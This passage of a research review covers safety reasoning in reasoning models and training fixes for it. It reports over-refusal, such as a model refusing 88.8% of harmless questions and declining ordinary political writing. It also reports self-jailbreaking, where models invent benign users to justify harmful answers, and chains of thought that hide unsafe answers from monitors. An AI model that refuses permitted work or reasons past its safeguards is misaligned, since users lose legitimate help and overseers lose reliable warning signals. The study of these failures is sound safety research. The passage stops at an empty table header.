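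This is good evidence that perceived harmfulness affects the answer and that excuses lower perceived harmfulness. The causal evidence is incomplete, though, because the results of the rewriting experiment include changes in internal scores but not how many answers became refusals once the excuse was removed. s1.1-7B also scored much higher on compliance than the original Qwen model at the last token of the user's prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Training on mathematics had made it more inclined to comply, so the excuse may partly result from a decision that was already forming.

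### When a charitable guess is good enough

Most of these excuses lower *p*, the decision rule's estimate of the probability that the person asking means harm, without any evidence. Guessing that a user is a security tester adds no information, because the model could make the same guess about a thief who typed the same words. The estimate already included any honest testers who send this request.

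Some excuses alter other parts of the rule. Hoping for a good outcome raises *b*, the benefit of answering, and citing a legal exception lowers *h*, the harm. The appeal to fiction is also weak because a method for making a bomb deadlier works whether or not the reader is writing a novel, so the answer helps a wrongdoer just as much.

Models can still give people the benefit of the doubt, as long as they also consider how severe the harm could be. If the chance of bad intent is 10%, the user is probably honest whether the request is mild or grave. In the earlier example, that is reason enough to answer the mild request, where the threshold is 20%, but not the grave one, where it is 1%.

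By Bayes' rule, lowering the estimated chance of bad intent from 10% to 1% means moving the odds from 1:9 to 1:99. That takes evidence 11 times as likely to come from an honest user as from a wrongdoer. A verified institutional account might provide that. A claimed profession provides much less, because anyone can type it, and a profession that the model made up provides nothing.

The fault is therefore that the model doesn't require more evidence as the harm grows, even though it often identifies how bad the harm is. In the chain about the pipe bomb, it writes that such devices are illegal and extremely dangerous, and in the chain about the tax calls, it writes that the calls could be a felony. In both, it then makes the kind of excuse one might make for somebody asking how to get into a locked filing cabinet.

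This diagnosis goes beyond what Yong and Bach tested. They chose requests that a model should plainly refuse, because the wording makes bad intent so likely that even a fairly mild harm would justify refusal. Self-jailbreaking occurred in all six StrongREJECT categories, from disinformation to violence, but the categories aren't ranked by severity. A direct test would pair ambiguous requests that differ only in how severe the potential harm is, and check whether the model accepts the same guess about the user in both.

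### Warnings in place of refusals

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each chain of thought into three stages. In risk awareness, the model notices or misses the danger. In risk analysis, it works out what the danger means for this request. In response strategy, it plans the answer. They ran 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts through Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70b. A safety classifier judged the answers, and another model judged whether the first stage had identified the risk.

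In nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in the main analysis, the model identified the risk and then overrode that judgement. For R1, the figure was 93.7%.

These overrides fall into three patterns. In every model, 57% to 59% were warnings, where the model reasoned that a disclaimer made it acceptable to answer. Another 37% to 41% were benign reframings, which resemble the excuses about intent and education in the table above. The remaining 2% to 5% were logical fallacies, in which contradictory instructions in the prompt led the model to reason its way past its own safeguards.

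Mao and colleagues call all of this self-jailbreaking, but they use the term more broadly than Yong and Bach do. WildJailbreak's prompts are written to trick a model and may already contain the innocent story. A model that accepts the story is too easily persuaded, but the user supplied part of the argument. The broader definition also helps explain why the two studies report such different rates. If the warnings are excluded, overrides account for about 40% of R1's unsafe answers, which is within Yong and Bach's range of 20% to 60%.

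A model can also make the mistake of treating a warning as if it reduced the harm. Unlike inventing a user, this doesn't require the model to believe anything false about who is asking. A poisoner already knows that poisoning people is illegal, so warning them of this doesn't change *p*, *u* or *h*.

A warning can be the right response to a milder request. Someone who asks which cleaning products to use together may hurt himself by accident, and a caution about fumes lowers that risk because he wants to avoid the harm. Mao and colleagues suggest that training may not have given these models a clear signal of when to refuse outright. If so, they are using warnings, which suit accidental harm, for requests where the danger is deliberate misuse.

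### Two remedies

For the simpler remedy, Yong and Bach took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 in which a model reasons about requests using AI companies' usage policies. They added these to s1.1-7B's original 1,000 training problems and retrained the model from the Qwen starting point. Its harmful answers fell sharply, and its mathematics and science scores did not suffer. They did the same with a Llama model.

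| Harmful answers (%) | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama version | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Requests rephrased in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |

The protection against jailbreaks is notable because the 50 examples contained only plain malicious requests, but it is incomplete. Training on all 1,000 examples lowered the Llama version's WildJailbreak rate only to 21.4%, and the researchers conclude that the training data also needs to include jailbreak tricks.

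Even after the extra training, about 37% of s1.1-7B's safe answers followed a chain of thought that contained self-jailbreaking. The chain included speculation that the user might be a researcher, but the model still refused. Yong and Bach found that the model's compliance score had dropped, and they attribute these refusals to that drop.

The training seems to have lowered the threshold *p*\* in the decision rule more than it corrected the estimate of *p*. That is a reasonable fix for openly malicious requests, but a general drop in willingness to help should also affect ambiguous and harmless ones. The researchers did not report a test of over-refusal, so we don't know whether the 50 examples improved the model's judgement or only made it more cautious.

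Mao and colleagues tried to correct the faulty step itself. Their method, Chain-of-Guardrail, starts with about 15,000 harmful requests and the chains a model writes in response. A classifier identifies which override pattern, if any, each chain contains. The model then repairs its own chain in one of two ways. Safety Recomposition keeps the passage where the model recognises the danger and rewrites the analysis and plan that follow. Safety Backtrack keeps the original chain and adds a final self-check of the faulty step. The model writes a new answer based on the repaired chain, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the result.

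The table below shows the results for Qwen3-32B, the largest model they trained. Lower is better in the first four rows and higher in the last.

| | Original | Safety Recomposition | Safety Backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, Sorry-Bench (%) | 48.2 | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Harmful requests answered, StrongREJECT (%) | 12.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| WildJailbreak (%) | 35.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Jailbreaks rewritten by another model (%) | 80.4 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
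| Average score in mathematics, science and code | 85.8 | 84.9 | 83.6 |

The method's main advantage is that it costs the model little reasoning ability. SafeKey, a rival method, was about as safe as Safety Backtrack on average but left the same model with an average reasoning score of 75.0. The StrongREJECT row also qualifies Yong and Bach's finding. Qwen3-32B was already a reasoning model before Safety Backtrack training, and it answered only 12.3% of those requests, compared with 60% to 95% in their study. The two groups used different graders, but reasoning training evidently doesn't have to lead to near-total compliance.

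Every training example in Safety Backtrack contains the original excuse, followed by a correction and a safe answer. The excuse serves only as context for the self-check, and the model isn't trained to imitate it. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the whole chain, including the excuse, undid much of the benefit of learning to reject it and raised the model's failure rate on the rewritten jailbreaks from 26.8% to 59.8%.

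Mao and colleagues, like Yong and Bach, tested safety only on harmful prompts. Their classifier detects whether the model overrode its judgement of risk, not whether doing so was reasonable given the stakes. A model trained this way could learn to treat every reassuring thought about a user as a mistake. It would then stop making excuses for seriously harmful requests, but it would also stop giving users the benefit of the doubt on mild ones, where doing so is justified.

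### Whether the chain decides the answer

All of this assumes that the chain of thought helps determine the answer. The prompt alone might instead determine it, with the model then writing reasoning to match. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models. Three had learned to reason by distillation (the Llama-8B and Qwen-7B versions of R1, and Qwen3-8B). The fourth was gpt-oss-20b, which they describe as trained with deliberative alignment.

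The experiment used 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five separate chains of thought, and for each chain it wrote five answers. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the chain affects compliance, the scores of answers that follow the same chain should vary less than the scores of all 25 answers to the prompt.

| Average standard deviation of scores | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain |
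|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop is an artefact of the arithmetic, so the averages overstate the effect of the chain. If a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance, the standard deviation over all 25 answers is about 0.20. When those answers are split into five groups of five, the average standard deviation within a group is only 0.08, even though the chain had no influence.

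Evidence from individual prompts is more convincing. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five chains of thought in response to a request to teach someone identity theft, and ten answers were sampled for each chain. The model refused all ten times after three of the chains and complied fully all ten times after the other two. Chance can't plausibly produce that pattern, so for prompts like this one, what the model wrote in its chain determined whether it complied.

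To find out where in the chain this happened, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected 32 such prompts for each of two models. They cut each chain off after the first sentence, the second, and so on, and had the model continue ten times from each point. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after one sentence. They then supplied different opening sentences and had the model continue 15 times from each. The openings below are shortened.

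| Request | Opening followed by compliance | Score | Opening followed by refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 |
| Build a hoax website to cause panic | "I need to figure out how to create a hoax website" | 0.77 | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 |
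| Write insults about a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments to leave" | 0.99 | "the user is asking for help" | 0.00 |
| Plan a large eco-terrorism attack | "I'm trying to figure out how to outline a plan" | 0.90 | "I came across this query where someone is asking" | 0.00 |

The model tends to comply when its chain of thought opens by treating the task as its own, and to refuse when it opens by describing what someone else wants. There are exceptions, such as an opening about needing to work out how to "educate someone" on identity theft, which mostly led to refusal. The same openings had broadly similar effects on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models learned from R1's chains of thought.

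The last two rows are the study's most troubling results on severity. The model swung between refusal and nearly full compliance on both schoolyard insults and a terrorist attack. If it had been weighing the harm, its response to the attack should have been much harder to change. A few examples can't show how often this happens, and the researchers selected prompts for their instability. Still, on these prompts, a phrase with no bearing on the harm outweighed any judgement of how bad the harm was.

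gpt-oss-20b reached its decisions more gradually, over the course of the chain. Distillation may be the reason, since a distilled model learns to imitate the look of deliberation and has never been rewarded for where it leads. Yamaguchi and colleagues offer this as a possibility and note that the models also differ in size. The prompts differed too. All three of the unstable prompts they print for gpt-oss-20b are borderline, such as a request for help with a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. A longer deliberation is to be expected there. It wasn't always a good one, because the model refused to help with that post after three of its five chains, and arguing against surrogacy is ordinary politics.

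s1.1-7B's chains about the credit cards and the pipe bomb both begin with "I need to", the kind of opening that often led R1-Distill-Llama-8B to comply. If s1.1-7B works the same way, it may already have been likely to comply before it mentioned a security tester. But the excuses also have some effect of their own. When Yong and Bach attached them to the original harmful requests, the requests got past the safeguards of the Qwen model s1.1-7B was built on, and of models from other families. An excuse probably strengthens a leaning toward compliance that the model's training and its first sentence have already created.

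### Chains and answers that disagree on safety

A chain of thought can influence an answer without reliably predicting it. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each on about 41,000 prompts from harmfulness and jailbreak datasets. Two judge models scored the chain and the answer separately on twenty safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). A chain or an answer counted as unsafe if it scored 4 or more on any principle.

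The chain and the answer can disagree in two ways. In a leak, the chain is unsafe but the answer is safe. When a user asked how to poison someone's food, the Chinese model GLM-Z1-9B refused and suggested calling the emergency services, but its chain had already covered doses, ways to hide the taste and how to avoid detection. In an escape, the chain looks harmless but the answer is unsafe. When asked for recipes that might exist in the video game Half-Life 2, the same model planned categories of game items in its chain, then gave instructions for real firebombs and pipe bombs in its answer.

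Self-jailbreaking differs from both of these because the excuse is visible in the chain. An escape is worse for anyone who monitors chains, because the chain contains nothing to flag. The Half-Life chain contains no assessment of the risk, so there was no judgment of severity to improve at that stage.

On average, chains of thought were more harmful than answers in all 15 models, but the gaps were small. The largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. That figure is averaged over twenty principles, so it equals a little over half a point on a single principle per prompt. The two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models tested, though their scores agreed with human annotators' scores about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

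Counts of serious violations complicate the claim that chains of thought are the more dangerous part. Li and colleagues report these counts for three small open models on 2,000 prompts held out from the main set, before and after a treatment that pushes the model's internal activity towards safety.

| Unsafe cases | Chains before | Answers before | Chains after | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
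| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 551 | 587 | 390 | 489 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 354 | 360 | 197 | 203 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 237 | 212 | 54 | 161 |

A case with an unsafe chain and an unsafe answer is counted in both columns, so the difference between them is escapes minus leaks. Before treatment, both R1 distillations had slightly more escapes than leaks, and only MiMo had more leaks than escapes.

The treatment removed 77% of MiMo's unsafe chains of thought but only 24% of its unsafe answers. Afterwards there were 161 unsafe answers and 54 unsafe chains, so at least 107 of those answers, or two thirds, followed a chain that looked safe. The model had become safer overall, but its chains had become a much worse warning of unsafe answers.

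The opposite error, a false alarm, also occurs. Yong and Bach's retrained model sometimes made an excuse and then refused, and a monitor that flagged every excuse would have flagged more than a third of that model's safe answers. An excuse in a chain is therefore evidence of trouble, but how strong that evidence is depends on the model's training, and a single chain doesn't show whether the excuse changed the outcome.

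These studies also mostly involve models whose developers made no special effort to shape what the chain reveals. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its chain reveals. In a model like this, fewer visible excuses could mean that the model no longer makes them or only that it no longer writes them down. Resampling answers from a fixed chain, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem because it tests whether the chain changes the outcome without assuming that its wording is accurate. But this method requires control over the chain, which outside researchers generally have only for open models.

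## Adding safety reasoning to open models

Yong and Bach made s1.1-7B much safer with 50 safety examples but didn't test it for over-refusal. Other researchers who trained open models to reason about safety did test for it. In most of their results, harmful answers fell steeply but needless refusals rose, whereas OpenAI reported that both fell for o1. In the worst case, a model refused nearly nine in ten harmless questions.

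The main exception is case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA), which Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. It reduced both kinds of error, though it reduced over-refusal only slightly.

### Detailed rules and illustrative cases

Jin and colleagues suspected that small models reason poorly from long lists of rules. They drew a comparison with law, where statutes state general rules and precedents show how to apply them to particular facts.

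Their rule list followed OpenAI's published guidance and covered twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to election misinformation. It permitted translation, classification and historical discussion of hazardous material, and otherwise required a one-sentence refusal. The alternative to this list was a brief principle, such as reflecting on social norms and the law, with example cases.

They first put each version into the prompts of two Llama 3 chat models and Deepthought-8B, a reasoning model, without training any of them. Cases gave better protection than rules on every test of harmful requests, but for the Llama models they were often worse than no safety instructions. One of the attacks was PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it gets past the refusals. Against the smaller Llama, PAIR succeeded 44% of the time without safety instructions, 78% with the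 rules and 72% with the cases. Against Deepthought-8B, the figures were 84%, 56% and 48%.

Safety reasoning at run time therefore helped the model that already tended to reason, but made the chat models easier to trick. Telling a model to analyse the request first may make the attacker's story more likely to succeed if the model would otherwise refuse at once. The rule list also made all three models significantly less helpful on XSTest's harmless questions.

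Jin and colleagues think that a list of prohibitions encourages a model to match requests to clauses. Such a model may refuse a question about eliminating jobs at a company because it contains the word "eliminate". It may also answer a harmful request because no clause seems to cover it. Given the rule list, the smaller Llama classified a question about professional hitmen's assassination techniques as breaking none of the rules and began to answer, even though the list included violent crime. The same model refused the question when it had no instructions.

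A case can also show which facts made the difference. Suppose an instructor wants attack code for students to use on a practice website. A rule against generating cyberattacks forbids this outright. A pair of cases, one about a practice website and one about a working bank, would draw attention to who could get hurt and whether the code would work elsewhere, which are roughly *h* and *u* in the decision rule.

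This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Jin and colleagues didn't test the brief principles without cases, so the advantage could come from a shorter prompt. They acknowledge that detailed rules demand more of a model's ability to follow instructions. Their published examples also contain little weighing. On the hitmen question, the version with cases generated reasoning that raised a possible educational purpose and called for an informative answer, but it then refused. Jin and colleagues count this reasoning as correct, although the refusal contradicts it.

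### Fine-tuning on reasoning or on plain refusals

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 500 harmful requests, with three kinds of reply. The first was the same refusal every time. The second followed plain deliberative alignment, with a chain of thought that cited the detailed rules for the request's category. The third used a chain of thought written with the brief principles and cases.

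The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded on StrongREJECT. PAP is a persuasion attack, here using a false account of the user's situation. The bottom row adds the reinforcement learning that makes up CADA.

| Successful jailbreaks (%) | Llama-3-8B, PAIR | Llama-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
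| Fixed refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| CADA | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Cases again did better than rules and preserved more helpfulness on XSTest. Fixed refusals also beat the rules in every column, and on Deepthought-8B they beat even CADA by a wide margin, but models trained on fixed refusals began to reject benign requests indiscriminately.

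The comparison may also understate what reasoning from rules can do. Each model wrote its own training examples, and GPT-4o discarded the poor ones. The smaller Llama kept only one of its 135 examples about weapons of mass destruction, while Deepthought-8B kept 45 of 135. The same Llama kept 353 of its 1,000 examples about privacy, so it had the least training data where a mistake could do the most damage. Deliberative alignment needs a model that can already reason well from the policy when given the text. OpenAI had such a model, but an 8-billion-parameter chat model evidently can't do this well enough.

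### How CADA rewards reasoning

CADA's reinforcement learning uses only harmful requests, 500 of them in the main experiments. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and receives a reward of

- −1 if it complies,
- 0 if it refuses without reasoning,
- 1 if it refuses after reasoning.

Training subtracts the recent average reward from each score. If the average is 0.4, a reasoned refusal counts as +0.6, a bare refusal as −0.4 and compliance as −1.4. As reasoned refusals become common, the average rises and training starts to discourage bare refusals. A penalty with a weight of 0.01 also grows as the model's behaviour drifts from that of an earlier version, which helps preserve its willingness to answer other requests.

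CADA's reward requires some reasoning but doesn't assess its quality, because Jin and colleagues found that the chains behind correct refusals were generally sound. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Its classifier labels a sentence as safety-aware only if the sentence identifies harmful intent and uses that as a reason to withhold help. CADA's reward also ignores severity, so refusing to find a pirated copy of a video game earns as much as refusing to help with a nerve agent.

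On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, CADA reduced compliance from 10.3% to 6.3% for the smaller Llama and from 25.8% to 9.0% for Deepthought-8B. But under PAIR, Deepthought-8B still complied 77.2% of the time, down from 81.3%. The smaller Llama answered 89.1% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 88.0%, and Deepthought-8B answered 91.2%, up from 88.8%. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points.

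Like OpenAI's results, these show fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. But XSTest has only 250 harmless questions, so the improvement in over-refusal amounts to about three questions for one model and six for the other. The safer conclusion is that CADA reduced harmful answers without increasing needless refusals. Fine-tuning on the same kind of reasoning did increase needless refusals, lowering the XSTest scores to 85.2% and 86.6%.

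Another of their methods may explain why CADA avoided that loss. They trained the models on pairs of refusals, marking the one that gave reasoning as better than the one that didn't. This brought the XSTest scores to 88.8% and 90.8%, almost as high as CADA's, even though the data contained no harmless requests. Discouraging refusals without reasoning may matter more for over-refusal than the content of the reasoning.

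Jin and colleagues tested plain deliberative alignment only in the fine-tuning experiments, on StrongREJECT and XSTest. They did not give it a reinforcement learning stage or include it in the HEx-PHI and capability comparisons. Their results therefore favour cases over rules for small models at the fine-tuning stage, but don't show how CADA compares with the full method that OpenAI used for o1.

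### RealSafe-R1 and the cost of training only on refusals

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, tried to make DeepSeek's distilled R1 models safer. They found that when R1 received safety policies for different categories, it sometimes avoided the stricter ones by assigning a request to a less restrictive category. This is a problem for policies with a severity scale, because the model can assign a dangerous request to a lenient tier.

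They therefore dropped the policies and chose only prompts that a model should clearly refuse. They told R1 to look for risks while reasoning and, if it found obvious ones, to refuse with words such as "sorry" or "cannot assist with". After removing replies without an explicit refusal, they had 10,000 examples from direct requests and 5,000 from jailbreaks. They used these to fine-tune five distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

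On unmodified StrongREJECT requests, all five models' harm scores fell from between 0.25 and 0.62 to 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the PAIR attack, the largest model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. Its average in mathematics, science and coding dropped by about one point. The published average rose because it also includes a truthfulness test, on which the model gained nearly 8 points.

After training, the smaller models refused many more safe requests, although Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in such refusals as slight. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 8.4% of XSTest's harmless questions before training and 88.8% afterwards. After training it also refused 98.0% of the unsafe questions, so its Youden's J (the refusal rate for unsafe questions minus the rate for harmless ones) fell from 0.27 to 0.09. J also fell for the smallest model but rose for the three larger ones,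 from 0.22 to 0.62 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The same examples taught the small models to refuse almost everything that looked suspicious, while the larger models became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Even the largest model refused to answer "How do I best execute a risky plan?" Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data lacked harmless requests.

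### STAR-1 and the effect of adding harmless examples

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the source of Yong and Bach's 50 examples, kept the policies. Wang and colleagues collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight categories and wrote a policy for each category. R1 then reasoned over the matching policy and answered each request. GPT-4o scored every example on safety, use of the relevant rules and quality of reasoning. 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and Wang and colleagues reduced these to a balanced set of 1,000.

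They fine-tuned the same five distilled models as Zhang and colleagues. The share of safe answers, averaged over four tests, rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the largest. Average reasoning scores fell by 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and rose by 1.3 for the largest. The strict filter improved safety, since training on 1,000 examples with middling scores instead left the two smallest models about 12 points less safe on average.

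Over-refusal was again a side effect. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models averaged 68.9% on XSTest, with a partial refusal counting as half an answer. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite STAR-1's harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording. For example, "How to break into a house?" might become a question about breaking into a locked Excel spreadsheet. Adding 915 of these examples raised the XSTest average to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe answers from 94.0% to 90.3%.

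The table below compares the three methods. For STAR-1, the starting refusal rate comes from Zhang and colleagues' tests of the same two base models.

| Method | Base model | Training data | Harmful compliance (%) | Harmless XSTest questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADA | Llama-3-8B | 500 harmful requests | 19.4 → 8.1 | 12.0 → 10.9 |
| CADA | Deepthought-8B | 500 harmful requests | 48.7 → 23.0 | 11.2 → 8.8 |
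| RealSafe-R1 | R1 distillation, 7B | 15,000 reasoned refusals | 54.5 → 1.5 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 | R1 distillation, 32B | 15,000 reasoned refusals | 69.0 → 15.5 | 4.8 → 18.8 |
| STAR-1 | R1 distillations, 7B and 8B | 1,000 policy-based examples | 49.5 → 6.0 | about 9 → 31 |
| STAR-1 plus harmless requests | R1 distillations, 7B and 8B | 1,915 examples | 49.5 → 9.7 | about 9 → 22 |

The figures for harmful compliance can't be compared between methods because CADA's come from StrongREJECT under the PAP attack, RealSafe-R1's from XSTest's unsafe prompts, and STAR-1's from the average of four tests.

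The models also differed in how often they refused before this training. Both of CADA's base models already refused most plain harmful requests, so the training had less refusal to add. The R1 distillations complied with many such requests, so teaching them to refuse was likely to cause some over-refusal, as in OpenAI's experiment on o1-mini.

### What reasoning adds to exposure to refusals

A model fine-tuned on reasoned refusals learns from both the reasons and the refusals. RealSafe-R1 has no control that separates their effects, but Jin and colleagues' fixed-refusal models provide one. On Deepthought-8B, training on reasoning stopped fewer jailbreaks than training on fixed refusals but caused much less over-refusal.

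Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting the chains of thought from STAR-1 and training on the answers alone. The table gives the average share of safe answers.

| Safe answers (%) | With chains of thought | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| R1 distillation, 1.5B | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1 distillation, 8B | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 chat model, 1.5B | 94.1 | 94.9 |
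| Qwen2.5 chat model, 7B | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model, 8B | 91.4 | 97.7 |

The chains made the reasoning models safer, especially the smallest, but the chat models did better without them. Format may explain part of this difference, because answer-only training gives a reasoning model no example of a safe chain. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in this experiment, so the results can't show whether the chains also helped the models recognise harmless requests.

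*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) distinguishes the statement that a model won't help from the reason it gives. After training on 1,024 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered 24% of XSTest's harmless questions if the examples contained only refusal statements, 36% if they contained both statements and reasons, and 71% if they contained only reasons. It complied with 3% or less of the harmful prompts in all three cases. Training on more statement-only examples made over-refusal worse, as the model answered 48% of the harmless questions after 256 examples and 24% after 1,024.

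The stock wording of a refusal therefore seems to cause much of the damage. These reasons were part of the training answers, not a separate chain of thought, so a model may not need to deliberate to benefit from them. The result also casts doubt on RealSafe-R1's data, which Zhang and colleagues filtered so that every answer contained an explicit refusal.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes that refusals spread because training a model to refuse one prompt also affects prompts that the model treats as similar. Fine-tuning on plain refusals made two models resist over 90% of harmful requests, but it also raised their refusal rate on prompts that only sounded toxic to over 20%. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle parts of training. Giving a reason for each refusal might limit this spread by tying the refusal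 to a feature that harmless prompts lack.

### Methods from 2026

More varied data seems to reduce over-refusal. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that STAR-1 and training on direct refusals both made models over-refuse more than they did before training. The paper's own method had the same problem with 500 examples, but over-refusal became almost negligible with 3,000. The paper's proposed explanation is that a larger set covers a wider range of harmful and benign requests.

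Other researchers have the model make its safety decision before it generates its chain of thought. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that this balances the two kinds of refusal better than two earlier methods did, though over-refusal remains a problem in some settings.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* goes in the opposite direction and trains a model to explore harmful ideas in its chain. The paper argues that safety reasoning in open models is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. On 1,000 harmful prompts, four open models mostly kept their chains harmless, and when a chain did become harmful, the answer tended to follow. The proposed training gives a harmful prompt's chain and answer separate rewards:

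*r*(chain) = the smaller of 0.3 and the chain's harm score

*r*(answer) = 1 − the answer's harm score.

Each reward applies only to its own part of the text. When the researchers instead applied the combined reward to the whole reply, the chains became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. The paper reports that the resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its class and size. But in one published example, the model sketches a blackmail scheme in its chain before refusing, the same kind of leak seen in R1.

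Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, reward four things: an explicit safety assessment in the chain, the absence of harmful content, agreement between chain and answer, and constructive advice alongside a refusal. They also try to stop safety training from damaging reasoning ability. At each step, they calculate the change to the model's weights that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and the change that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict (their product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative), they replace *g*ₛ with

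*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²)·*g*ᵣ.

Suppose a model has only two weights, *g*ᵣ is (1, 0) and *g*ₛ is (−0.5, 1). Their dot product is −0.5, and the corrected safety change is (0, 1), which no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee is approximate and holds for small steps.

Sun and colleagues report better safety and significantly less over-refusal in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The correction protects skills such as mathematics and coding, which RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 had already largely preserved. Any reduction in over-refusal more likely comes from the reward for useful advice and the benign requests in the training mix.

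### Severity in the training data

None of the three main methods was tested for whether compliance follows severity, and their harmful examples could hardly have taught models to scale compliance that way. Severity matters only when intent is in doubt, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose requests with clearly unacceptable intentions. STAR-1's policies allow graded responses, such as asking a clarifying question when a request might be harassment or toning down sexual material. But Wang and colleagues excluded borderline requests from the data, so the models had little opportunity to learn those responses. The harmless requests that Wang and colleagues added later, which resemble harmful ones, teach a model to recognize whether a request is harmful but not how severe the harm would be.

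*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to training on severity. Its reward model learned from pairs of examples ordered by how seriously a response violates a set of guidelines. The model picked the safer of two examples substantially more accurately than the other models tested, and most of that gain came from the severity-ordered pairs. Much of the test used pairs built the same way as the training pairs, so the result mainly shows that the model learned the intended ordering.

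This model only scores answers, but a developer could use its scores to train a model that writes them. CADA gives a reward of −1 for any compliance with a harmful request. Giving −1 for the pirated game and −20 for the nerve agent would give the model an incentive to be more careful about the second request, as long as the training data also included requests whose purpose was unclear.

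## The same model with its reasoning switched off, shortened or lengthened

Most of the comparisons so far changed a model's training along with its reasoning. Altering only the chain of thought of one trained model isolates the effect of reasoning more cleanly, because the weights, and therefore the safety training, stay the same in every condition.

Researchers can force a model that always reasons to reason less or more, for instance by inserting an empty chain of thought so that it has to answer at once. Or they can use a hybrid model, which is trained to answer with or without reasoning, and switch its thinking mode on or off.

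Neither forcing an empty reasoning chain nor using a hybrid model's thinking switch completely isolates the effect of reasoning. A model trained to always reason before answering has not seen empty chains in training, so it may refuse or write nonsense for reasons unrelated to the request. Hybrid models largely avoid this problem, but the switch may not turn all reasoning off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that on competition mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens with thinking on and still wrote 4,062 with it off. A developer may also have given one mode better safety training than the other, in which case a difference between the modes could come from that training rather than from the reasoning.

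### Cutting and stretching the chains of R1's distilled models

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered the chains of thought of the six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. To remove the reasoning, they began each reply with an empty chain. To shorten it, they supplied a single sentence noting what the user had asked for and that the model could answer without much thought. To lengthen it, they deleted the marker that ends the chain whenever the model wrote it, sometimes adding the word "Wait". They stopped once the model had tried to finish ten times or had written 10,000 tokens.

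The tests used 310 StrongREJECT requests and 250 WildJailbreak prompts. The safety classifier Llama-Guard scored each reasoning chain and answer together. It was right on 88.2% of the 272 responses that people had also labelled.

| Safe responses (%) | Normal chain | No chain | One-sentence chain | Lengthened chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
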